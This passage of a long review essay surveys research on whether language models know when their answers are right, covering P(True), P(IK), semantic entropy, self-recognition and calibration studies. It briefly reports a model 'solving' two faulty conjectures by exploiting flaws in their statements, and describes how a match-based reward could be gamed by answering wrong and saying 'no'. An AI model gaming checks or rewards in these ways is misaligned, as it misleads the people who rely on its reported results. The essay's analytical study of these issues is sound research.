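On mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly all scoring methods, and some medium-sized models gained nothing from the P(True)-like score. The gain grew steadily with the computing power used in training only when measured relative to the room left for improvement, rather than in percentage points, and only with some methods, such as having the model explain its judgement and then give a mark out of ten. When Song and colleagues varied the answering model and the judging model separately, they found, as in 2022,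 that stronger judges help more and that stronger models' errors are harder to detect.

Song and colleagues found that filtering raised accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, by less than 1 percentage point, even for a 72-billion-parameter model that was right 41% of the time. The apparent conflict with the 2022 paper may come from how each study filtered answers. Song and colleagues filtered the answers to each question separately, while Kadavath and colleagues pooled answers to different questions. A pooled filter can raise accuracy by rejecting answers to obscure questions. Both results would follow if P(True) on trivia mostly reflects whether the model has learned about the subject, and is a poor guide to which of its candidate answers is right.

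Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models could recognise a fact as true before they could produce it, but in most cases this gap closed with more training. When the researchers later changed a fact, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one too.

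Something similar happens with real facts that a model has only partly learned. Asked about basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. These raw figures overstate the advantage of checking over recall, because guessing would get half the true/false questions right and almost none of the scores. If guessing counts as 0% and perfection as 100%, checking reaches 68% and recall about 50%. The researchers also supplied the wrong scores, and the model might have found its own mistakes harder to reject.

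Training can also make a model better at answering without making it better at checking answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to solve mathematical problems and then had them judge another model's solutions. Their accuracy as judges stayed at 46% for the smallest model, fell from 60% to 55% for the next, and rose from 64% to 69% for the largest. Other copies, trained only to judge their own solutions, became better judges at every size and solved problems about as well as the copies trained to solve them. These results concern extra training, not model size, so they do not refute the 2022 claim.

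### Token loss and answer entropy

Kadavath and colleagues also tried to detect errors without asking the model about its answer. The simplest signal was the average loss per token on the model's most probable answer. They used the average instead of the total because harder programming problems tend to need longer programs, so the total would partly measure length. Right answers on TriviaQA tended to have lower loss, and the model did poorly on all the HumanEval problems where the loss was high.

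Another signal came from the idea that a model repeats itself when it knows the answer and makes up a variety of answers when it doesn't. Entropy measures this variety:

$$H(A \mid Q) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\bigl[-\log P(A \mid Q)\bigr]$$

The average is over the answers $A$ that the model gives to question $Q$, and the researchers estimated it from 200 samples per question. It is low when a few strings have most of the probability.

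Entropy helped separate right answers from wrong ones on TriviaQA, but on HumanEval it became less useful as models got larger. Larger models solved harder problems, but they often wrote many different working programs, so their entropy was high even when they could solve the problem. Putting 30 samples into one prompt and measuring the model's loss on the whole text failed in the same way. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that entropy was not a robust measure of whether a model knows an answer. These signals can rank answers, but they don't measure calibration because none of them is a probability of being right.

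### Semantic entropy

The problem with code also affects ordinary answers, though less severely. Suppose a model answers "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 30% of the time and "France's capital is Paris" 20% of the time. The entropy of these strings is 1.03, the same as if the model had answered Paris, Lyon and Marseille in those proportions, although only in the second case is it unsure of the capital.

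Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers before measuring entropy. They sampled ten answers to each question and used GPT-3.5 to check whether one answer implied another. Two answers went into the same group if each implied the other. The probability of a group $c$ is the total probability of its strings, and semantic entropy is

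$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x).$$

In the example, it is 0 for the first model and still 1.03 for the second. A simpler version uses the share of samples in each group, so it doesn't need the model's probabilities, and it performed about as well.

Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with P(True) on five sets of questions, using six chat or instruction-trained models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Averaged over the 30 combinations, the AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for ordinary entropy. P(True) had the advantage of a prompt containing the other sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples from the same dataset, while semantic entropy used no correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues take these results to mean that models hold more information about their own errors than the 2022 paper had shown.

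P(True) still has some advantages. It improved with model size while semantic entropy stayed at about the same level, so the gap between them may be smaller for stronger models. It also scores individual answers, whereas semantic entropy gives one score per question and so would not distinguish "Jefferson" from "Monroe" in the example of the third president. Semantic entropy is also zero when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not catch such errors, but P(True) might, at least in principle.

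The grouping can also go wrong. In one case, some samples gave the full date of a television service's launch and others gave only the year. The method put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

For code, the obvious next step is to group programs by what they do. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) did this with symbolic execution, which analyses a program's behaviour for whole classes of inputs at once. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input. They first showed that ordinary tools for comparing the meaning of sentences don't work for this, because they put most programs into a single group. The 2022 problem was the reverse, with every variation in the code counted as disagreement.

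With the new grouping, AUROC on Python problems was between 0.83 and 0.86 for all five models tested. Averages of token probabilities did worse. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the length-adjusted probability of the whole program scored only 0.58. Bouchard and colleagues also tested P(True), and methods based on their grouping came first in 11 of 15 combinations of model and test. So the idea behind the 2022 entropy measure was sound for code, but the measure needed a way to recognise equivalent programs.

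### Can a model tell that an answer is its own?

Language models typically have no explicit way to distinguish text they wrote from text someone else wrote, according to a footnote in the 2022 paper. P(True) depends only on the text in the prompt, so it would have been identical if a person had proposed "James Monroe" in exactly the same prompt. In this sense, "self-evaluation" is ordinary evaluation of an answer that came from the same model.

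This seems right for base models, but less so for models with further training. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model responses that it and four other models had written to the same 20 prompts. They measured how spread out its next-token predictions were as it processed each response. The instruction-trained version made more confident predictions on its own text than on the others', while the base version showed almost no difference.

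Llama's responses might just have been easier to predict, so G. and Lindsey repeated the test with all five models. Each model was most confident on its own text. The effect was roughly absent in models with 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. In a model family with published checkpoints, the effect first appeared when developers trained the model on example responses.

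A model may be unable to name a text's writer even if the writer affects its predictions. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models which of ten models had written a text, and their accuracy was close to chance.

A chat model's input also labels some text as the user's and some as the assistant's, meaning the model's own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed the same answer under one label or the other and then asked for the model's confidence in it. They tested six open instruction-trained models on MMLU. When the answer carried the assistant's label, P(True) was 15.8 percentage points higher on average, and ECE was higher by 0.098. For GPT-5.2, the difference in P(True) was 7.6 points.

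Two features of the design complicate the result. On MMLU, the researchers put each of the four options in turn under the assistant's label, so most of these "own" answers were ones the model would not have chosen. When they asked the model to state its confidence, they also changed the wording along with the label, from "your answer" to "the answer". The effect also appeared with open answers, where the average difference in P(True) was 7.5 points on MMLU, 9.4 on TruthfulQA and 19.5 on GSM8K.

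These results are compatible with the footnote, because the models were reacting to a label and did not have to recognise their own writing. But they show that the footnote's reasoning no longer covers normal use, where a chat model's answers always carry the label. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it, which lowered the average ECE of P(True) from 0.288 to 0.190. The base versions of the same models, which had no labels, averaged 0.096, so the label explains about half of the difference between the chat and base models.

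### P(True) in small and frontier models

*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) tested P(True) on four open models and GPT-4.1 in September 2026. The models answered in their own words, without seeing answer options, and then judged their answers. MedMCQA consists of questions from medical entrance exams.

| Accuracy / AUROC of P(True) | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
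|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65% / 0.71 | 56% / 0.62 | 42% / 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60% / 0.51 | 60% / 0.51 | 40% / 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% / 0.73 | 48% / 0.66 | 31% / 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48% / 0.71 | 38% / 0.67 | 19% / 0.67 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 36% / 0.57 | 35% / 0.67 | 20% / 0.65 |

Smaller models are generally less accurate, but they don't generally have lower AUROC. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that a model need not be highly capable to judge its own answers usefully. In the 2022 results, larger models judged their answers better, but those results came from four models that differed only in size, whereas these five come from different developers and had different training. Each model also judged only its own answers, and the 2022 cross-size test showed that a stronger model's errors are harder to spot. GPT-4.1 may therefore be a better judge with a harder task. Having every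 model judge the same answers would show whether it is.

Kapikiran and colleagues call their measure "Calibration-AUC", but it is an AUROC, which measures ranking rather than calibration. One of their examples, which used the same true/false prompt on several sampled answers, shows the difference. For the question of which US state produces the most peaches, GPT-4.1 assigned probabilities of 98–99% to three versions of the right answer, California, and 42% to the wrong answer, Georgia. The ranking is perfect, but 42% is high for a wrong answer, and judging whether it is reasonable would take many such cases. The prompt also required the model to judge whether an answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", so a model could mark down a true answer for being uninformative.

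GPT-OSS-120B's P(True) was no better than guessing on any of the three tests. The probability it assigned to the text of its answer was somewhat informative, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74. Kapikiran and colleagues do not explain why P(True) failed. GPT-OSS-120B normally reasons at length before it answers, and a prompt that requires an immediate one-letter answer may not suit it.

The study also included a counterpart to the brainstormed samples, in which the prompt listed the model's other candidate answers. This raised AUROC in 7 of the 15 combinations of model and test and lowered it in 8, so the study did not reproduce the clear gain found in 2022. Kapikiran and colleagues removed duplicate answers from the list, which may have contributed to the different result. The 2022 prompt kept duplicates, so "Thomas Jefferson" appeared twice.

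## Predicting in advance whether a question can be answered

A model can estimate P(True) only when there is an answer to evaluate. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that they know the answer, before answering. A program could use this estimate to decide whether to let the model answer, look something up first, or pass the question to a person.

One advantage of predicting in advance is speed. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports that confidence scores computed before the response were ready in 25–44 milliseconds, while those computed afterward took tens to hundreds of seconds. The drawback, as with semantic entropy, is that every answer to a question gets the same score.

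### How the training works

Kadavath and colleagues first considered having the model write its confidence as text, in steps of 10%, much as Lin and colleagues had done with GPT-3. They hoped solved examples in the prompt would help this version on unfamiliar tasks, but early experiments showed no major gains. They therefore added a second output to the model, called a value head, which turns the model's internal state at a token into a single probability. A new head must be trained before its values mean anything, so prompting alone cannot produce P(IK) in this form.

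To create training labels from the model's own answers, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at T = 1. The prompt included ten other trivia questions with their answers to keep the format consistent. Each sampled answer produced one training example, which paired the question with the label "know" if the answer was right or "don't know" if it was wrong. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones therefore appeared 20 times with "know" and 10 times with "don't know". The examples left out the sampled answers, so the head had to predict success from the question alone.

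The loss was cross-entropy, which is $-\ln p$ for a "know" label and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a "don't know" label, where $p$ is the head's probability. Averaged over the 30 copies of this question, it is

$$L(p) = -\tfrac{20}{30}\ln p - \tfrac{10}{30}\ln(1-p).$$

The slope of this curve is

$$L'(p) = -\frac{2}{3p} + \frac{1}{3(1-p)},$$

which is negative below $p = 2/3$, zero at $2/3$ and positive above it. The loss is 0.637 at the minimum, compared with 0.693 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.838 at $p = 0.9$. The contradictory labels thus push the head towards the model's success rate on the question.

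Thirty answers give only a rough estimate of that rate, typically off by about 9 percentage points if the true rate is 2/3. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, train a similar estimator with the same loss and show why this noise does not bias training. The loss is linear in the label, so its expected value is still lowest at the true probability. The noise makes each training step less reliable, though, and Kadavath and colleagues found they needed an unusually large batch of 7,680 examples per step. They applied the loss only at the last token of the question but trained the whole model, not just the head.

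A model's success rate can overstate what it knows. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the GPT-3 study, gave the example of asking for a composite number (a product of two smaller whole numbers) from 1 to 100. Of the 100 numbers, 74 qualify, so a model that picked at random would be right about three-quarters of the time without knowing what "composite" means. A P(IK) of 75% would accurately predict this model's success rate but misrepresent what it knows. A success rate can also understate knowledge, because the researchers marked trivia answers by comparing strings, and a right answer in an unexpected wording could count as wrong.

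### Ranking transfers better than calibration

On trivia questions not in the training set, P(IK) was very well calibrated for the larger models and somewhat less so for the smallest. Kadavath and colleagues then tested the 52B model on other tasks, comparing a version trained only on TriviaQA with one also trained on LAMBADA, arithmetic and writing Python functions. Neither version was trained on GSM8K.

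| Test | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

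GSM8K was the only test unfamiliar to both versions, and AUROC on it rose from 0.624 to 0.752. This suggests that more varied training helps on new tasks, though one test is weak evidence. The large gains on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python are not evidence of generalization, because the second version had trained on questions of those kinds.

The version trained on trivia did worst on LAMBADA. It gave low P(IK) values to nearly all the passages, and its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50%. The problem was milder on arithmetic. P(IK) ranked the arithmetic questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was worse than on TriviaQA, where its ranking was less accurate.

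Ranking can survive a change of task while calibration fails because the head computes a score $s$ and converts it to a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

Training on trivia matches the average score to the model's success rate on trivia. On a new task, the features that raise or lower the score may still rank the questions correctly even if the scores are too low overall. Suppose a model can solve half of a set of problems, and P(IK) is 40% for those it can solve and 10% for the rest. The AUROC is 1, but a program that let the model answer only when P(IK) was above 50% would reject every question. Adding 1.3 to the log-odds of every score would turn 40% into 71% and 10% into 29%, which would lower the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.084 without changing the ranking.

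Li and colleagues tried Platt scaling, which rescales a model's scores to fit known success rates. On a set of emergency diagnoses, it lowered Kimi K2.6's Brier score from 0.219 to 0.124, while the AUROC stayed at 0.686. The method needs known results from similar questions, which a new task lacks. A standard correction wouldn't work either, because the direction of the error can change. On GSM8K, P(IK) was mostly underconfident after training on trivia and overconfident after training on four tasks, although its calibration improved overall.

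For the Brier scores in the table, Kadavath and colleagues compared P(IK) with a yes-or-no outcome, counting a question as known if more than half of the 30 answers were right. The question with 20 right answers therefore counts as known, and the ideal forecast of 67% has a squared error of 0.11. Even a head that had learned its training target perfectly would not get a perfect score. The GSM8K scores, like the small models' P(True) scores, overstate predictive skill because most of the answers were wrong.

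The AUROC for arithmetic may also overstate how well the method works. The problems ranged from "4 plus 9" to calculations such as 622 × 363 − 596, so the size of the numbers alone would largely predict success. Still, after training on trivia alone, AUROC on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python rose with model size, so the larger models had learned something that carried over better. Kadavath and colleagues also compared two models to see whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or only how hard a question is.

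A confidence estimator's results on its training task are a poor guide to how it will do elsewhere. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, using saved versions of Olmo 3 7B from different points in its training on text. They trained small add-ons to rate the model's answers to trivia questions, one using a version 10% of the way through training and another using the final version. On the final version, the two add-ons had similar AUROCs, 0.870 and 0.885, but on the early version the first scored 0.860 and the second 0.671. They must have relied on different features, which could not be seen from the test on the final version.

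Wang and colleagues then trained an add-on on two versions of the model at once, using correct labels for one and random labels for the other. Its performance generally collapsed on the version with random labels but did not drop on the other. Evidently, many different estimators fit the same training data, and only some of them work when conditions change. These add-ons received an answer as well as a question, but the same argument applies to P(IK).

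### Source material and hints

Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on questions with no supporting text, then tested whether information in the prompt would change it. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the 52B model's P(IK) was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%.

Adding the relevant Wikipedia articles that come with TriviaQA questions also raised P(IK) on average. Shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. The researchers cut very long articles to 7,000 tokens, which may have removed the answer from some.

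This result rules out the simplest explanation of P(IK), that it only reflects how obscure the question sounds. The charts show the change in P(IK) but not in accuracy, so they don't establish that 78% was the right number. The test also didn't include articles on the same subject that lacked the answer. An article that mentioned rodeo halls of fame but left out the founding date might have raised P(IK) too.

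The experiment with hints on GSM8K had better controls. In one problem, a school class needs 400 points for a trip, and the task is to work out how many more it needs from facts about four pupils. The full hint is a worked solution that calculates each pupil's points, adds them up to 255 and gives the answer, 145. The researchers showed the model different fractions of such hints, and P(IK) generally rose as they revealed more. The rise was more consistent in the version trained on four tasks.

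They also compared three kinds of hint on that version:

- Good hints led to the right answer and gave the highest P(IK).
- Bad hints were solutions by the 52B model that had reached a wrong answer. P(IK) was lower than with good hints, but Kadavath and colleagues say the models were "partially fooled".
- Irrelevant hints came from other problems, and they reduced P(IK).

The result for irrelevant hints shows that P(IK) did not simply rise with the amount of text. The difference between good and bad hints is harder to interpret. P(IK) could distinguish them if the head could partly detect whether the reasoning was sound, which would be impressive in a model trained on neither these problems nor hints. But the right value of P(IK) depends on how often the model succeeds after reading each hint. A bad hint may contain several correct steps before its mistake, so some rise in P(IK) could be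 justified.

Li and colleagues measured what was missing in 2022. They require confidence to change by as much as the chance of success does when the evidence changes:

$$c(x_t) - c(x_s) \approx p^*(x_t) - p^*(x_s).$$

Here $x_s$ and $x_t$ are the same question with different evidence, $c$ is the confidence before answering, and $p^*$ is the probability of a right answer. Calibration alone does not guarantee this. Suppose a model always answers a question correctly with an article and never without it. A confidence of 50% in both cases would be calibrated over the pair but would not help decide whether to fetch the article.

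One test used questions that require three facts, each of which leads to the next. The researchers asked the model whether it had enough information to answer and compared the probabilities of "answer" and "seek more". Every prompt with evidence had three paragraphs, with irrelevant paragraphs in place of any missing facts. When the prompt contained the first two facts but not the last, the model was right only 6% of the time, yet its confidence was 71%. After the model was trained on success rates, its confidence in the same situation was 16%.

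A medical case shows the difference in more detail. A newborn had Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder that an X-ray can suggest but only a biopsy can confirm.

| Evidence shown to the model | Right answers | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 96% | 50% |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 100% | 97% |

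The trained confidence was still too high without the biopsy, but it rose sharply when the decisive evidence arrived.

These results make the rodeo example less reassuring, because a model's confidence can rise when it is given relevant text that does not allow it to answer. The untrained model is a poor proxy for P(IK), which was trained on success rates. But Li and colleagues also trained an estimator only on cases with complete evidence, and it did worse on every measure than one trained on varied evidence. P(IK) was also trained under a single condition, the question without supporting text.

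### Training models to say whether they know

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, returned to asking the model in words. They gave the model a TriviaQA question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer, to which it replied "yes" or "no". Because the second conversation did not include the model's answer, this reply measures the same thing as P(IK), but more coarsely.

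Simple agreement between the two replies is a poor measure for a model that is usually right. Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, and its "yes" or "no" matched the outcome 90.7% of the time. It would have matched more often by always saying "yes". Park and colleagues therefore used a measure from psychology:

$$d'_{\text{type2}} = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate}).$$

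The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model said "yes", and the false alarm rate is the share of wrongly answered questions for which it said "yes". The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A model that says "yes" at the same rate for both groups scores 0, whatever the rate. Gemini scored 0.68.

The training method, ESMA, makes many copies of the model and adds random noise to each copy's parameters. Each copy answers both questions and receives a reward. ESMA then moves the original model's parameters towards the noise that produced the highest rewards, and repeats the process. This suits the task because the reward depends on two separate conversations, which ordinary gradient training cannot easily link.

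| | Says "yes" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

If the reward depended only on whether the model's prediction matched the result, a model could earn the maximum by deliberately answering every question wrong and always saying "no". The actual scheme gives that strategy 1 point per question and gives 2 points for a right answer with a "yes".

For Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, the score rose from 0.29 to 1.02. The published rates imply that the original model said "yes" to 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, the figures were 71% and 31%. The AUROC of its probability of "yes" rose from 0.601 to about 0.75. P(IK) reached 0.864 on the same dataset, but with a far larger model and a different way of deciding which questions counted as known.

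Some of the improvement carried over to a format the model had never trained on, a single prompt that told it to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. With this prompt, the model chose appropriately between answering and abstaining 78% of the time, up from 60%.

Park and colleagues also tested invented facts, to rule out that a model answers "yes" whenever a subject is familiar. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on the answers to questions about fictional events, then applied their method using only TriviaQA. The score on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that the model's predictions are based on its own knowledge.

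The other figures from that test weaken the conclusion considerably. The model answered 51.09% of the fictional questions correctly, so saying "no" every time would have matched the outcome in 48.91% of cases. Its actual predictions matched in 48.97%, down from 53.92% before the training. A match rate this low is compatible with a positive score only if the model said "yes" to at most about 3% of the questions, so the 0.65 depends on very few replies. As with P(IK) on LAMBADA, the model's overall confidence was badly wrong on the new material, regardless of how well it ranked the questions.

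### Models without special training

In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) tested whether self-knowledge transfers between subjects in models that had no training of this kind. Eleven models each attempted about 150 tasks that implicitly required a skill from another domain, such as arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Wang measured confidence through behaviour, including how much a model bet on its answers and whether it skipped a question or used a tool. The benchmark's transfer index is the average correlation between these signals and the model's accuracy in the hidden domain. The index ranged from 0.019 to 0.175, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and Wang concludes that self-knowledge does not meaningfully transfer between domains.

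The index ignores the sign of each correlation, so it is positive even for random data. With 150 tasks, chance alone would give about 0.065, and some of the models scored lower. The low values are evidence against the kind of transfer Wang tested. But the index uses only a model's average accuracy in each of eight domains, so it cannot measure whether the model distinguishes hard questions from easy ones within a domain. P(IK) did make that distinction on arithmetic after training on trivia, which is compatible with the low index values.

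In another of Wang's experiments, models predicted their success on tasks that combine two domains. On 112 such tasks, every model's average confidence was above 73%, but no model was right more than 54% of the time. Some drop in accuracy should be expected when a task needs two skills. A model that succeeds at each of two independent steps 70% of the time will complete both only 49% of the time. The models' confidence did not fall enough to reflect this.

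Wang also gave models their own calibration scores to see whether they would act more cautiously. The rate at which models attempted tasks in their weak domains by themselves and failed was 60.0% without the scores and 60.5% with them. Adding an instruction on how to use the scores lowered it to 51.4%. An outside program that handed over tasks in weak domains cut it to 14.3%, but much of that drop follows from the definition, because a task that is handed over can't count as a failure. Of the tasks the program handed over, 39% did not need to be.

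### One hundred open conjectures

Recalling a fact is a short process, and a model may show signs of success before it starts. Success at long reasoning is harder to predict. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes attempts to predict success from a model's internal activity before it begins to write. For GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, a linear predictor had an AUROC of only 0.64 for whether the majority of five answers would be right. A small neural network reached 0.76, so part of the signal was present in a nonlinear form. However, the network did worse than the linear predictor at predicting the model's exact success rate.

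Research mathematics is an extreme case. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, half little known and half moderately well known, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. On August 12, 2026, the model estimated its probability of success on each one. By September 1 it had attempted them all, using literature searches, computation and several copies of itself working in parallel.

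The researchers excluded 13 problems. Eight had been solved before the model made its forecasts, including two that the model solved while drawing up the list. The other five had faulty statements, and the model had "solved" two of these by exploiting the fault. One of the faulty statements covered an equation for a range of values of a parameter $a$ but did not exclude $a = 0$, where the equation imposes no condition.

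The model solved nine of the remaining 87 problems, with proofs or counterexamples that the researchers checked in the proof language Lean. Its forecast chance of success averaged 61.7%, which would have meant about 54 solutions.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
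| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351. Forecasting 10% for every problem would have given a better Brier score of 0.093. The AUROC was 0.714, so a solved problem usually had a higher forecast than an unsolved one. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a promising reduction for a proof. For example, it forecast 85% for a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid, reduced the conjecture to two conditions on the signs of certain quantities, but could not prove them.

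The ECE covers only problems that the model chose itself and gave a forecast of 50% or more. Discarding lower forecasts does not by itself explain the overconfidence, since a calibrated forecaster would still solve 60% of the problems it rated at 60%. But the ECE does not measure calibration on those lower forecasts. If the model had also given 5% to 913 other problems and solved 5% of them, its ECE over all 1,000 would have been only 0.045. The request for 100 problems may also have inflated the forecasts, because the model could meet it only by rating every problem at 50% or higher.

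The evidence for a useful ranking is weaker than the AUROC suggests. Five of the nine solutions came from two groups of closely related problems. When Khaitan and colleagues accounted for such groups, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing. Eight of the solutions were on the little-known half of the list, where the AUROC was 0.73, and the only one on the other half had one of the lowest forecasts there. The researchers also do not report how much effort the model put into each problem. If it worked longest on the problems it had rated highest, that alone could explain some of the ranking's apparent accuracy.

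## Self-knowledge or question difficulty

P(IK) can predict a model's success well even if the model has no self-knowledge. Some questions are hard for every model, and the value head could learn to recognise them by features such as an obscure name or a long multiplication. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged this alternative explanation and compared two models to test it.

The two explanations predict different results for questions that only one of two models can answer. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would rate the same questions as hard. If it reflected each model's own knowledge, each model would give higher values to the questions that it alone could answer.

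The second result would still not prove that a model can consult its own knowledge. If a model is good at sport and bad at geography, its P(IK) could follow that pattern because the training labels came from its own answers. Anyone with a record of those answers could learn the same pattern. Privileged access means having information that such an observer lacks, such as an internal sign that the model has found the fact it needs.

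### Two models with different training data

Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same architecture but different training data. A was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and B on a single copy of that dataset mixed with a larger, lower-quality collection of web text. The researchers then trained each model to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question, using its own results on TriviaQA. On the test set, they looked only at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

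| Average P(IK) | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher values to the questions it could answer. General difficulty alone can't explain this, because a harder group of questions would lower both models' averages. Instead, A's average is 5.5 points lower in the second column than in the first, while B's is 6.8 points higher.

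The difference is unlikely to be due to which questions happened to be in the test. P(IK) lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation within a group can't be much above 0.5. Even with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be only 2.6 points.

Still, a gap of about 6 points is small. Model A gave an average of 41% to questions it got wrong and 46% to questions it got right. Assuming the values in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, the gap would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.57. On all TriviaQA questions, the 52B model reached 0.864.

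The design probably made the gap smaller than it would be between unrelated models. Both models' training data included the high-quality dataset, so A and B had learned many of the same facts, and many of their disagreements may have been near-ties. If A answers a question correctly 60% of the time and B 40%, even perfect P(IK) values would differ by only 20 points. The 6-point gap is decent evidence that P(IK) contains some information specific to the model, but poor evidence of how much. It also can't show whether that information came from inside the model or from its record.

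### Swapping the training labels

Kadavath and colleagues came closer to testing privileged access in another experiment. They trained P(IK) on model A's results, starting once from model A and once from model B, and then did the same with B's results. Because both models learned from the same results, any advantage a model had in predicting its own results had to come from the model itself.

| Model whose success is predicted | AUROC, starting from A | AUROC, starting from B | Brier score, starting from A | Brier score, starting from B |
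|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8633 | 0.8631 | 0.1491 | 0.1497 |
| Model B | 0.8460 | 0.8717 | 0.1582 | 0.1443 |

B predicted B's success better than A did, by 0.026 in AUROC, but A had no such advantage in predicting its own success. The results were similar on the questions where the models differed, and Kadavath and colleagues called them "mixed but encouraging".

The figures fit two explanations equally well. Only B may have had some access to its own knowledge, or each model may have gained 0.013 from predicting itself while B was also 0.013 better than A at judging questions in general. In the second case, the two effects would add up to 0.026 on B's results and cancel out on A's. The table has no error bars, so training noise could also account for much of the difference.

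### The same test on newer models

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran a similar exchange with newer models. They fine-tuned one model to predict, from an MMLU question alone, whether a given model would answer it correctly. Llama3-70B's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. These accuracies reveal little, because Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU correctly and a predictor that always said "yes" would have done about as well. AUROC is more informative:

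| Model whose success is predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 (Llama3-70B) |
| Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.753 (Qwen2.5-72B) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.730 | 0.737 (Llama3.1-8B) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.728 | 0.703 (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, separate comparison | 0.719 | 0.751 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.756 | 0.714 (Qwen2.5-7B) |

In each pair, as in 2022, only one model predicted its own correctness better than the other model predicted it. Averaging over both models in a pair removes the effect of one being a better predictor in general, and leaves an advantage for self-prediction of 0.013, 0.009 and 0.005 in the three pairs. These advantages may be only noise, because Qwen2.5-7B's score for predicting itself differed by 0.011 between the two comparisons. Xiao and colleagues concluded that models have little or no privileged information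 about their own correctness.

Knowledge of the subject mattered far more when the predictor could also see the answer. With the answer visible, Qwen2.5-72B judged Llama3-70B's answers with an AUROC of 0.875, while Llama3-70B scored 0.788 on its own answers. Training on other models' results also helped. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on the results of eight models predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a version trained only on its own results.

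### Questions on which models disagree

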